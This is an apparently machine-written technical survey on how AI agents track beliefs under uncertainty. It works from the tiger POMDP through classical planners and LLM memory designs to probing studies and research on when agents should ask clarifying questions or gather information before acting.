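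Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy is worth more than a given amount. The result holds even with discounting, but it then matters less in practice. At γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 100 carry less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a planner can ignore them and still get as close to the true value as anyone is likely to need. It may be unable to tell whether that value is slightly above or slightly below the threshold. Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable in general, according to *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

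### QMDP, point-based methods and POMCP

Approximate planners give up some accuracy for speed. The three kinds described here all need a model of the problem, or at least a simulator.

*QMDP* starts from what each action would be worth if the agent could see the state. In a single round with the tiger visibly on the left, opening the right door is worth 10, opening the left door −100, and listening 9, since the agent would lose 1 point by listening and then open the right door. QMDP averages these values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average. In effect, it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is. At a belief of 0.5, listening scores 9 and opening either door scores −45, so the agent listens. It opens a door when 110p − 100 exceeds 9, where p is the probability that the tiger is behind the other door. This requires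 p to be above 0.991, which takes a lead of three, the same as under the best rule.

The match is lucky, because listening is the only way to put off the choice. Suppose the agent can also wait, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and brings no report. QMDP assumes the agent will see the tiger after its next action, so it values waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, and it chooses to wait. The belief stays at 0.5, so the agent waits forever. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMDP as ignoring the observation model. It therefore gives an action no credit for what it reveals, and always ranks an action that only brings information below one that does nothing and has a smaller penalty. This does less harm where ordinary actions also bring useful observations, as when a robot sees the walls while it drives.

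*Point-based methods* compute values only for a sample of the beliefs that the agent can reach. From a starting belief of 0.5, the tiger agent can reach only beliefs that match a whole-number lead, so the table of leads from 0 to 3, with its mirror image for the other side, covers every belief it needs. In larger problems, the planner also stores how the value changes around each sampled belief to estimate the values of nearby beliefs. These estimates may be poor for beliefs far from the sample, such as those that follow a very surprising observation.

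*POMCP* replans at every step by running simulations. It draws a possible state from the belief, tries a sequence of actions in a simulator, adds up the rewards and repeats this many times, gradually favoring the actions that have done well. The tiger is on the left in some runs and on the right in others. The choice of action depends on the simulated reports, never on the tiger's position in that run, so unlike QMDP, the method accounts for the value of listening.

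A planner that samples states can miss rare disasters. At a lead of three, the tiger is behind the chosen door with probability 0.0055. If the planner draws only 100 states, there is a 58% chance that none of them has the tiger behind that door, and opening it would look like a sure 10 points. This does little harm when the penalty is 100, because opening is the right choice anyway. If the penalty were 10,000, opening would be worth about −45 points on average.

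### Skipping the prediction step

Chattopadhayay and Halder report that the first published version of their algorithm corrected the belief for each observation but left out the prediction step by mistake. In the tiger problem, this error has no effect while the agent only listens, but in the repeated game it affects the belief after the first opening. Suppose the agent opens the right-hand door at a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. The tiger then moves to a random door, so the belief should return to 0.5. The report that follows an opening is random, so the correction step leaves the belief unchanged. Without the prediction step, the belief stays at 0.970, and the agent immediately opens the same door again. The agent calculates an expected value of about 6.7 points for this second opening, but the true expected value is −45.

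Skipping the prediction step is an error that is harder to notice when the state changes slowly. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step. Three agreeing reports then justify a belief of 0.973 that the tiger is behind the door they indicate. Further reports can never raise that belief above 0.977, because the tiger may have moved and the latest report may be wrong. After ten agreeing reports, an agent that skips the prediction step would put its chance of being wrong at 1 in 34 million, when it is about 1 in 43.

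An agent should also become less certain while it isn't observing the state. If this tiger agent has a belief of 0.970 and then spends five steps on something else, its belief should drop to 0.65. The same applies to the two servers in the release task, which swap roles every few weeks, so a month-old reading of the status page is weak evidence of which one is live today.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

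The Bayes filter uses the agent's action only to predict how the state changed and to interpret the observation. It doesn't use the probability that the agent would choose that action. The agent can still learn about the state from the action's effect. Spaan describes two situations that look identical to the agent, and an action that moves it from the first to the second but does nothing if it is already there. After taking this action, the agent must be in the second situation, wherever it started. The prediction step computes this directly from the transition model T.

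*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a system that learns by prediction can go wrong here. Its example has a prize in one box and a frog in the other, but the argument also applies to the tiger. Suppose an expert can see the tiger and always opens the safe door. A learner gets records of many rounds, showing which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert saw beforehand. It correctly learns to predict that the expert will open each door half the time and always find the reward behind it.

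Now the learner has to act by itself, without seeing the tiger. It predicts that an expert would open either door with probability 0.5, so it picks one at random, say the right-hand door. It then treats its own choice as another entry in the records, where the tiger was always on the left when the right-hand door was chosen. The learner therefore becomes certain that the right-hand door is safe and expects 10 points, although the true expected score is −45. If it had picked the left-hand door, it would have been equally certain that that one was safe.

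The mistake comes from a common cause. The tiger's position determined the expert's choice, so that choice was good evidence about the tiger. It had no influence on the learner's choice. Ortega and colleagues use the notation of causal inference and write P(state | do(action)) for the belief after an action that the agent chose itself. If θ is the tiger's position, a is the action and o is the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are:

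P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The first update is correct when watching the expert, and the second is correct when acting. They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose this action in that state. Engineers who build controllers have rarely run into the problem, because they treat the action as an input to the model, not as something to predict. A model trained to continue a transcript predicts both actions and observations, so the two updates can be confused.

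The error can build up over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. When a learner that counts its own choices as evidence chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that the machine is the best by 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, so they are still twice as high as before the choice. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, this learner settled mainly on a wrong machine. The corrected learner ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three of its runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

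Something similar could happen to an agent trained on the work of human engineers. Suppose the engineers checked each build with colleagues in a chat that the logs don't include, so in the logs the release comes straight after the request. In those logs, a release command is good evidence that the build had been checked. If the agent issues the same command without any check and then reads it in its own history, it may act as if the build had been checked.

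Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between the two updates when later observations reveal most of the hidden state, and a large one when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. For training, they propose letting the learner act and then asking the expert what it would have done in the same situation. The learner is scored on predicting the expert's choice, while its own choices stay in the history. This requires an expert who is available during training and can see the hidden state. They considered getting the same result from recordings alone an open problem. Developers now also train agents by trial and error on tasks, where a false conclusion of this kind lowers the agent's reward, so the problem may be smaller in current agents than in a model trained only to predict text.

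A learner that updates its beliefs correctly would still do badly on the tiger problem if it copied this expert. It would know that its own choice of door is not evidence of where the tiger is, but it would open a door at random. An expert who can see the tiger never needs to listen, so the records contain no examples of listening for the learner to copy.

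## Choosing how a language model keeps track of what it has learned

In the release task, suppose the tests have passed once, the status page has shown "blue live" and the user hasn't replied. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.952 that the build is sound, 0.978 that blue is live, and 0.6 that the user still wants the update today. To work from this evidence, an agent built around a language model can reread the whole record before every action, keep a written summary of what it believes, or get the probabilities from a separate program.

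### What each design costs and loses

To keep the whole record, the scaffold appends every action and observation to the prompt, as Codex does until compaction. If each step adds 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the prompt at step 200 holds about 100,000 tokens, and the model has read about 10 million in total because it rereads the prompt at each step. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading but frees no space in the context window.

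When a model keeps a written summary, it rewrites the summary at each step using the previous summary, its last action and the new observation. The scaffold discards everything else, and the model chooses its next action based on the new summary. If the summary stays at 1,000 tokens, 200 steps use about half a million tokens, even with two model calls per step.

With computed beliefs, someone writes down the states and probabilities in advance. A program runs the Bayes filter after each observation and shows the language model only the result. With eight states, the arithmetic takes almost no time, so most of the effort goes into writing the POMDP.

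| Design | What the agent loses | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Nothing, until the context window fills | It overlooks evidence, or chooses differently when the same evidence is worded differently |
| Written summary | Whatever the summary leaves out | An error stays in the summary after the evidence against it has gone |
| Computed belief | Everything the POMDP leaves out | A wrong POMDP produces precise but wrong probabilities |

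Training can improve an agent that works from the whole record. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, trained an open-weight model on optimal decisions. In partially observed tasks, it came much closer to the best possible score than a model given only examples in its prompt. The optimal policy in such a task works from a belief, unlike the expert who could see the tiger, so its decisions show when to gather information.

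### Errors that stay in the summary

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) compared agents working from the whole record with agents working from a written summary. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 instances of each of five tasks, including Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a simulated customer-service problem. Working from the summary lowered success in many settings, by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. Agents that wrote summaries but also kept the record generally did better in those settings, which suggests that discarding the record caused the harm.

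Some summaries left out useful facts, and others contained reasoning mistakes or events that never happened. In Mastermind, a model might wrongly note that the secret code has no repeated digits. If the code is 4474, that note rules out the right answer, and the mistake carries over into the next summary. The models corrected themselves when new feedback contradicted the summary, but by then they had wasted turns. With the whole record, they could have gone back to the earlier feedback.

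The savings also varied by model. By step 20, V3's summaries averaged 21% of the length of the record, R1's 27% and Gemini's 52%. In Twenty Questions, Gemini copied every answer word for word, and its summaries became longer than the record. With summaries, R1 used 24% less reasoning text per step, even with the extra call, while Gemini used 48% more.

These models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Gemini had the smallest losses of the three but also kept the most text, so it is hard to say how much a stronger model would gain from better summarizing alone.

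### Training a model to write better summaries

Rewarding an agent only for finishing the task gives it little guidance on what to write in its summaries, so Lidayan and colleagues also graded the summaries while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In one task, the agent had to find a three-character code. A program worked out which characters were still possible in each position and gave the summary 1 point if it matched that result exactly and 0 otherwise. Grading stopped at the first wrong summary so that later ones weren't penalized for errors carried over from it.

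After training, the agent with graded summaries made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 with ungraded summaries and 9.7 with the whole record. Its longest prompt and reply together averaged about 800 tokens, compared with 2,050 with the whole record. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the agent made 8.3 wrong guesses per game with either graded summaries or the whole record.

Most tasks have no program that can compute the right summary. In a programming task where the agent questions a simulated user, the researchers graded each summary by how much it helped the model reconstruct the user's last reply. The agent's code then passed 47.9% of tests, compared with 45.5% without grading and 51.9% with the whole record.

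They also tried penalizing the longest summary in each run. On a test with 16 questions to research at once, the penalized agent did about as well as one that kept the whole record, while using a thirteenth of the memory. It had trained on only two questions at a time. None of these tasks lasted more than 20 steps, which is short for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls.

In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) have the agent record its progress instead of summarizing everything. If the task is to heat some milk and drink it, the agent notes its current stage, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions available and any observations it expects to need. They call this a belief state, but it contains no probabilities. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments in an average of 9.5 steps. ATLAS, the best earlier system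 trained on the same recordings, completed 65.4%.

Much of that gain may come from the training data, because the researchers had also filtered or replaced recorded actions that didn't advance the task. In a separate comparison on household tasks, a smaller model that read the whole record went from 48.5% to 84.5% with the improved recordings alone. Switching from the whole record to the progress notes raised that to 90.0%. With the notes, the model read half as much text but wrote about 70% more.

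### Putting uncertainty into words

A model might write "the key is in the kitchen" in its summary whether it is 99% or 55% sure. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) have one copy of a small model write separate claims about the world and mark each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second copy uses those claims and the latest observation to choose actions. They trained both copies together on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. The table gives average success rates.

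| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labels, both copies trained | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, belief writer not trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, summary writer not trained | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Whole record, trained | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The full method beats the plain summary by about 34 points, but that comparison changes both the labels and the training. When the writer is untrained in both versions, the difference is 11 to 12 points, which better estimates what the structured, labeled claims add. On the cooking game, however, Qwen3-4B succeeded less often with labeled claims (69.0%) than with the whole record (75.5%).

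Singh and colleagues checked whether the labels were accurate by converting them into probabilities and calculating a *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all claims. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Exaggerating makes the average score worse. If claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, stating 0.7 for each gives an average of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

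The labels scored 0.40 at the start of an episode and improved to 0.28 by step 14, but they never beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. The paper nevertheless describes them as well below 0.25 throughout. The way labels were converted to probabilities may partly explain the poor scores. It counts "unknown" as a probability of 0, so an agent that labels a true claim "unknown" gets the worst possible score, 1. The truth values also came from another language model.

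*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses memories that last from one session to the next. If an agent stores "the service is down" after an online service times out several times, it then avoids the service and never finds out that the service was only limiting its requests. Their system stores several candidate explanations, each with a confidence score, and shows them all when the agent looks up the subject. When a new observation supports an explanation, that explanation's score rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), where e is the language model's own estimate of the strength of the evidence. For example, a score of 0.7 with evidence of 0.6 becomes 0.88.

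In household tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded 59.9% of the time with this memory, 54.0% with the best rival memory and 22.4% with no memory. Success fell to 51.8% when the system stopped showing the agent the scores. On questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's answers with this memory scored 42.4 for overlap with the correct answers. The rival Mem0 scored 35.2 when the researchers ran it, but 41.0 in its developers' own results.

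Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, and the update rule can give results far from those of Bayes' rule. An observation that supports a different explanation cuts a candidate's score to 0.25, however much earlier evidence supported that candidate. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem hears the tiger on the left ten times and then on the right once. Under this rule, the score for "left" drops to 0.25, and "right" enters the memory with a score of at least 0.7. The correct probability of "right" is about 1 in 6 million. Trusting the latest observation makes more sense for facts that change, such as a user's address.

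### Computing the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their Belief-State Engine on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One version of the agent received computed probabilities, another kept a written belief, and a third saw only the latest observation. Each version played the same 40 episodes.

| | Computed belief | Written belief | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes won | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
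| Average number of times it chose to listen | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average discounted return | 3.06 | −12.00 | −12.00 |
| Tokens per episode | 1,270 | 249 | 459 |

Both agents without computed beliefs opened a door straight after the first report, which is right 85% of the time. The agent with computed beliefs usually waited for a second agreeing report. It was prompted to maximize the expected immediate reward, which means listening at 0.85 and opening a door at 0.970. As shown earlier, it is better to wait for a lead of three in a single undiscounted round, so an agent following this shortsighted rule opens a door too early even when its probabilities are correct.

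The difference in listening is clear, but the difference in wins is less certain. If the two sets of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six wins in either direction about 9% of the time. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the same settings, the agent with computed beliefs won only 21, or 84%.

In a larger task, the agent scanned six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, and tried to break into them. That makes 64 hidden states. Average returns over 40 episodes were 7.87 with written beliefs, −2.80 with computed beliefs and −5.40 with none, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that the ranking means little. The agent used the most text with computed beliefs, about 23,000 tokens per episode against 17,400 with written ones.

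Chattopadhayay and Halder calculate the Brier score by adding up the squared errors over all states, so an even split in the tiger problem scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. GPT-4o's written beliefs scored exactly 0.500, but this may only mean that it wrote them without numbers, because the evaluation counted any text without readable probabilities as an even split. In the larger task, computed beliefs scored 0.908, worse than the 0.779 for written ones, even though the program applied Bayes' rule exactly. Each agent chose its own scans, so the score also depends on how much useful evidence it collected.

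Calls to the model were expensive, so the researchers left out most of the comparisons they had planned. They did not run the classical planners QMDP and POMCP, seven of ten variations on the design, or a repeat with an open-weight model. They also did not test the most common design, an agent that rereads a growing record, so the study cannot show whether computed beliefs work better.

A separate program makes most sense where someone already knows the possible states and roughly how reliable each observation is. An operator can then read the agent's exact belief at every step. The program also flags any observation that should be impossible under the POMDP, which warns the operator that the POMDP may be wrong.

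### Two histories with the same belief

In the tiger problem, only the lead of one side over the other in the count of sounds matters, so an agent that has heard "left, left" should make the same choice as one that has heard "left, right, left, left". A tester can check this without access to the model's internals by finding pairs of different histories that imply the same belief, sampling the agent's choice several times after each, and measuring how far the two sets of choices differ.

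Chattopadhayay and Halder use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the agent's actions after two histories. It is 0 if the agent chooses each action as often after one history as after the other, and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it never chooses the same action after both. They planned to use 200 pairs with 32 samples per history, but instead used the pairs that occurred in the recorded episodes, with five samples per history. There were no such pairs in the tiger episodes and 24 in the larger task.

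With written beliefs, the median difference was 0.043, less than the 0.075 that a single different choice among the ten samples gives. But the upper quartile was 0.693, so in at least a quarter of the pairs the agent chose entirely different actions after equivalent histories. With computed beliefs, the median was 0 and the upper quartile was 0.229. The agent then gets the same prompt after both histories, so any difference comes from random variation in the model's answers.

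The agent with no belief did best on this test, with a median and upper quartile of 0. An agent that always does the same thing will pass, however bad its choices are. The test can show that an agent responds to something other than the evidence, but it has to be read alongside the agent's results on the task.

### Do models represent beliefs they never write down?

A language model might track a belief in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading, even if it never writes the belief out. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step, like a POMDP without actions or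 rewards.

In one simple case, the process repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "0, 0" can work out that the first 0 was the random digit, so the next digit must be 1. To predict well, the observer has to keep a belief about the current position in the cycle and update it with every digit.

With three hidden states, any belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. For one of the processes in the study, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear function from its 64 activations at each position to the ideal observer's three probabilities, and the function's outputs reproduced the fractal.

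The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the formula had not simply forced the activations into the expected shape. In another process, some distinct beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers could still distinguish these beliefs in the transformer's activations, but only when they combined the activations from all its layers. The transformer had therefore encoded more about the future than it needed to predict the next symbol.

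*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) later looked for similar structure in large pretrained models, also using hidden Markov models. It distinguishes two estimates that a model reading a sequence from such a process might represent, one of the current hidden state and one of the rules by which the process runs. The method compares the model's activations with the intermediate results of several known prediction algorithms, then changes the activations to check which of those results drive the model's predictions.

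Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, for groups of internal features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

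Changing the activations shifted the model's text in the expected direction for only one of the five groups. That group seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best random group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says they do not prove that the model tracks beliefs.

Games come closer to an agent's situation, because the experimenter knows the hidden facts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict facts such as an opponent's cards or secret role from a model's activations just before it chooses an action. The paper attributes weak play to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the hidden fact, but the model may not use it. For example, a model could encode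 the exact lead in the tiger problem and still open a door after one report.

None of these experiments involves an agent doing a long task with tools, where the correct belief is usually unknown. Outside researchers also can't normally read the activations of closed models, including the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can still give those models pairs of equivalent histories and compare the choices the models make.

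## Getting the agent to look and ask before it acts

A user tells an agent to delete "the old backup". Two files fit the description, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the March file and 0.4 to the June file. Deleting the right one earns 1 point. Asking the user loses 0.5 points and gets a true answer.

If a wrong deletion loses the agent 20 points, deleting the March file at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent should ask. If a wrong deletion loses it only 0.2, perhaps because the company keeps copies elsewhere, deleting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, so the agent should delete without asking, even though it is just as unsure as before.

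The *value of information* of a question is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action without it. If p is the probability of the likelier file and L is the number of points lost for a wrong deletion, this value is (1 − p)(1 + L), or 8.4 points in the first case and 0.48 in the second. If asking loses 0.5 points, the agent should delete without asking only if p is above 0.976 in the first case and 0.583 in the second. An agent that followed a fixed rule such as "ask if less than 90% sure" would ask too rarely in the first case and too often in the second.

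Usually the agent can also leave both files alone, for 0 points. With this option, the answer in the first case is worth 1 point instead of 8.4. That is still more than the penalty for asking, but leaving "do nothing" out of the possible actions can make a question look much more valuable than it is.

### Less doubt without a better choice

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the amount an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the agent's uncertainty about the two files is 0.971 bits.

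Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points for checking a log that identifies the right file with probability 0.9. The check would cut the agent's uncertainty to 0.459 bits on average, less than half its original level. If a wrong deletion loses 20 points, the check is still worth nothing. Even if the log indicates the March file, which raises that file's probability to 0.93, deleting it has an expected value of about −0.4. The agent would have to ask the user regardless of what the log showed, so it may as well ask straight away. If a wrong deletion loses 0.2 points, the same check raises the expected value of deleting from 0.52 to 0.88 and loses a tenth as many points as a question, so the agent should check the log and not bother the user.

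Information gain can also favor the wrong question. Suppose the user is equally likely to want or not want an email afterwards, and getting this wrong loses 0.01 points. Asking about the email removes 1 bit of doubt and asking about the file removes 0.971 bits, so an agent that maximizes information gain asks about the email. The answer about the email is worth 0.005 points, while the answer about the file is worth at least 0.48. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses a similar pair of facts to prove that there is no limit to how bad this ranking can be, even when both questions carry the same penalty and the best decision depends on both facts.

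### Rules for when to stop

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the calculation into a rule for when to stop asking. A language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each one. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. It acts once no result is above zero.

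They tested the rule on a game that mixes guessing an animal, for a reward of 1, with diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat with a doctor, for a reward of 10. The table shows the average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers picked the best alternative separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
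| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The result in the last row shouldn't occur if the estimates are right, because an agent that compares asking with acting can always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated what the answers would be worth. Its stated probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

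In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. They also compared value of information with information gain, using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user. The version based on value of information reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The version based on information gain asked up to nine and never scored above 0.540. The difference in scores is small, but there was little room for improvement, since a model that was shown the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619.

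When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, the value-based version reached similar scores with only two to four questions and corrections in total. It often answered first and waited to see if the user objected. This works for trivia, where a wrong answer does little harm, but if an agent deletes the wrong backup, the user can't get it back by objecting afterward.

Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can stop asking too early, as in the tiger problem. For example, if two facts would change the agent's choice only when it has both, it never asks for the first one.

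### Asking the wrong thing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which the researchers knew exactly what was missing. In one example, a model must identify an animal that can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure, it may need to know whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal is a shark, the first fact is enough. The researchers wrote 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the model requests one fact per turn from a fixed list and decides after each reply whether to request another or answer.

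They scored whether the facts the agent collected were enough to determine the answer, separately from whether the answer was right. Otherwise, an agent that guesses correctly can appear to have asked good questions. In an earlier medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model got 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete starting information alone.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always noticed that something was missing, classing only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many to pick helped only a little. They could solve the logic problems when given every missing fact, so weak reasoning doesn't explain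 these failures.

A bad first question did little harm if the model followed it with a good one. For 12 of 14 models, runs that first found a needed fact on the second question collected enough facts almost as often as runs that found one on the first, within five percentage points. The order of questions mattered more in medicine, where one finding determines which examination comes next. Medical runs that collected every needed fact but in the wrong order produced fewer right answers.

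Newer models also ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, though some of these were confirmations the user had requested. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. Each of the four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. If the agent had looked at the site first, it could have asked a better question.

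Answers may also help less when the agent is missing a constraint than when it is missing the goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that giving agents the information they requested would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is underspecified, but would raise compliance by only 4.5 points when a constraint is underspecified. This may be because an agent can't finish without knowing the goal, but can easily finish without noticing that it has broken a rule nobody mentioned.

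### Asking too much

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), agents question a simulated user about a software project. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after two or three rounds with an expert user but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague one. Most of those extra rounds clarified little. A vague user leaves the agent with more to find out but gives less useful answers, so greater uncertainty doesn't always justify asking more questions.

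Agents can also keep searching after judging their results useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compares several remedies. Giving Qwen3-8B permission to stop made it stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. Small models that were told their search budget tended to use all of it. Enforcing a stopping rule based on the agent's own judgments raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. A stated budget worked as well or better for several other models, so good results alone don't show that an agent stops for the right reason.

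*HESP* (2026) separates the choice of what to check from the choice of when to stop, in a task where agents investigate security alerts. Two of the five models almost never finished on their own (8% and 0% of cases), but they completed 69% and 86% when a separate program could also end the investigation. The other three already finished most cases, and the program's early stops made two of them slightly worse. When the program also chose the checks, by information gain per unit of cost, all five models did 17 to 21 percentage points better than with random checks. Without a language model, the program completed 91.7% of cases at the lowest cost of any version. However, this task has a known list of checks, and a program is much less suited to handling a vague request from a user.

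### Stopping too early

Many agents never ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information from tasks and lets the agent request it from a person. With full information, the models solved 86–91% of database tasks and 64–88% of software tasks within three tries. If they had to decide when to ask, the best result was 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks.

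*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper compares pairs of episodes in a text-based science world, one with the full task description and one with part of it missing or contradictory. In 62 pairs, the model succeeded with the full description and failed with the altered one. It could have asked about the task in those failed episodes, but in 59 of them it asked nothing.

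Agents have similar trouble with looking around. In *RoboQuest* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol control robots that must search, inspect and test objects. The models reliably carried out the physical steps when given the hidden information, but they failed most of the full tasks, mainly because they explored too little or made bad decisions.

More reasoning does not seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it needs more information.

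*SeekerGym* tests how much of a document agents can find and how well they can estimate how much they have found. It splits 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research into passages, shows the agent only the abstract, and has it search for the rest. The best of six mostly small models found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of the survey passages. One model did better with a shorter record of its work, finding 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages when it saw each retrieved passage only once and 30.2% when it reread all its searches and results. With the full record, its searches became repetitive after a few steps.

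The researchers also showed each model some of an article's passages and asked it to estimate what fraction of the article it had. Four of the six models' estimates were less accurate than always giving the average, and all six models guessed too high when they had almost none of the article. To correct for this, the researchers propose measuring typical errors on other articles and subtracting a safety margin from the estimate. They choose the margin so that the true fraction is within that distance of the estimate at least 90% of the time. The agent stops when its estimate minus the margin reaches a target.

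On Wikipedia, the margin was 0.38 for the best estimator and 0.74 for the worst. Even when the best estimator gives an estimate of 100%, the rule can guarantee only 62% of the article, so an agent with a target of 80% would never stop early. The 90% also applies on average over partial sets like those used to choose the margin. It may be lower when the agent decides to stop, because the agent stops when its estimate is unusually high.

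### Rewarding each question

In training, a reward at the end of a task doesn't distinguish useful questions from wasted ones. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game in which the agent must find a secret number between 1 and 100. If the agent asks whether the number is even, the answer removes half of the candidates, and the question earns 0.5. If it then asks whether the number is odd, the answer removes nothing, and the question earns 0. The reward depends on what the agent already knows, so a question that is useful on the first turn can be useless on the second.

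ECHO plays several games from the same start and compares each question's reward with the rewards at the same turn in the other games. The standard method, GRPO, gives every question in a game the same credit, based on the game's total reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method.

| Model | Games solved | Turns that removed no candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 38.6% |
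| Trained with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Trained with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not trained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

The comparison with GRPO shows the effect of credit assignment, because the two versions got the same rewards and differed only in how training assigned credit. A program that knew the secret and always picked the most revealing question solved 86.2%, so there is still room to improve.

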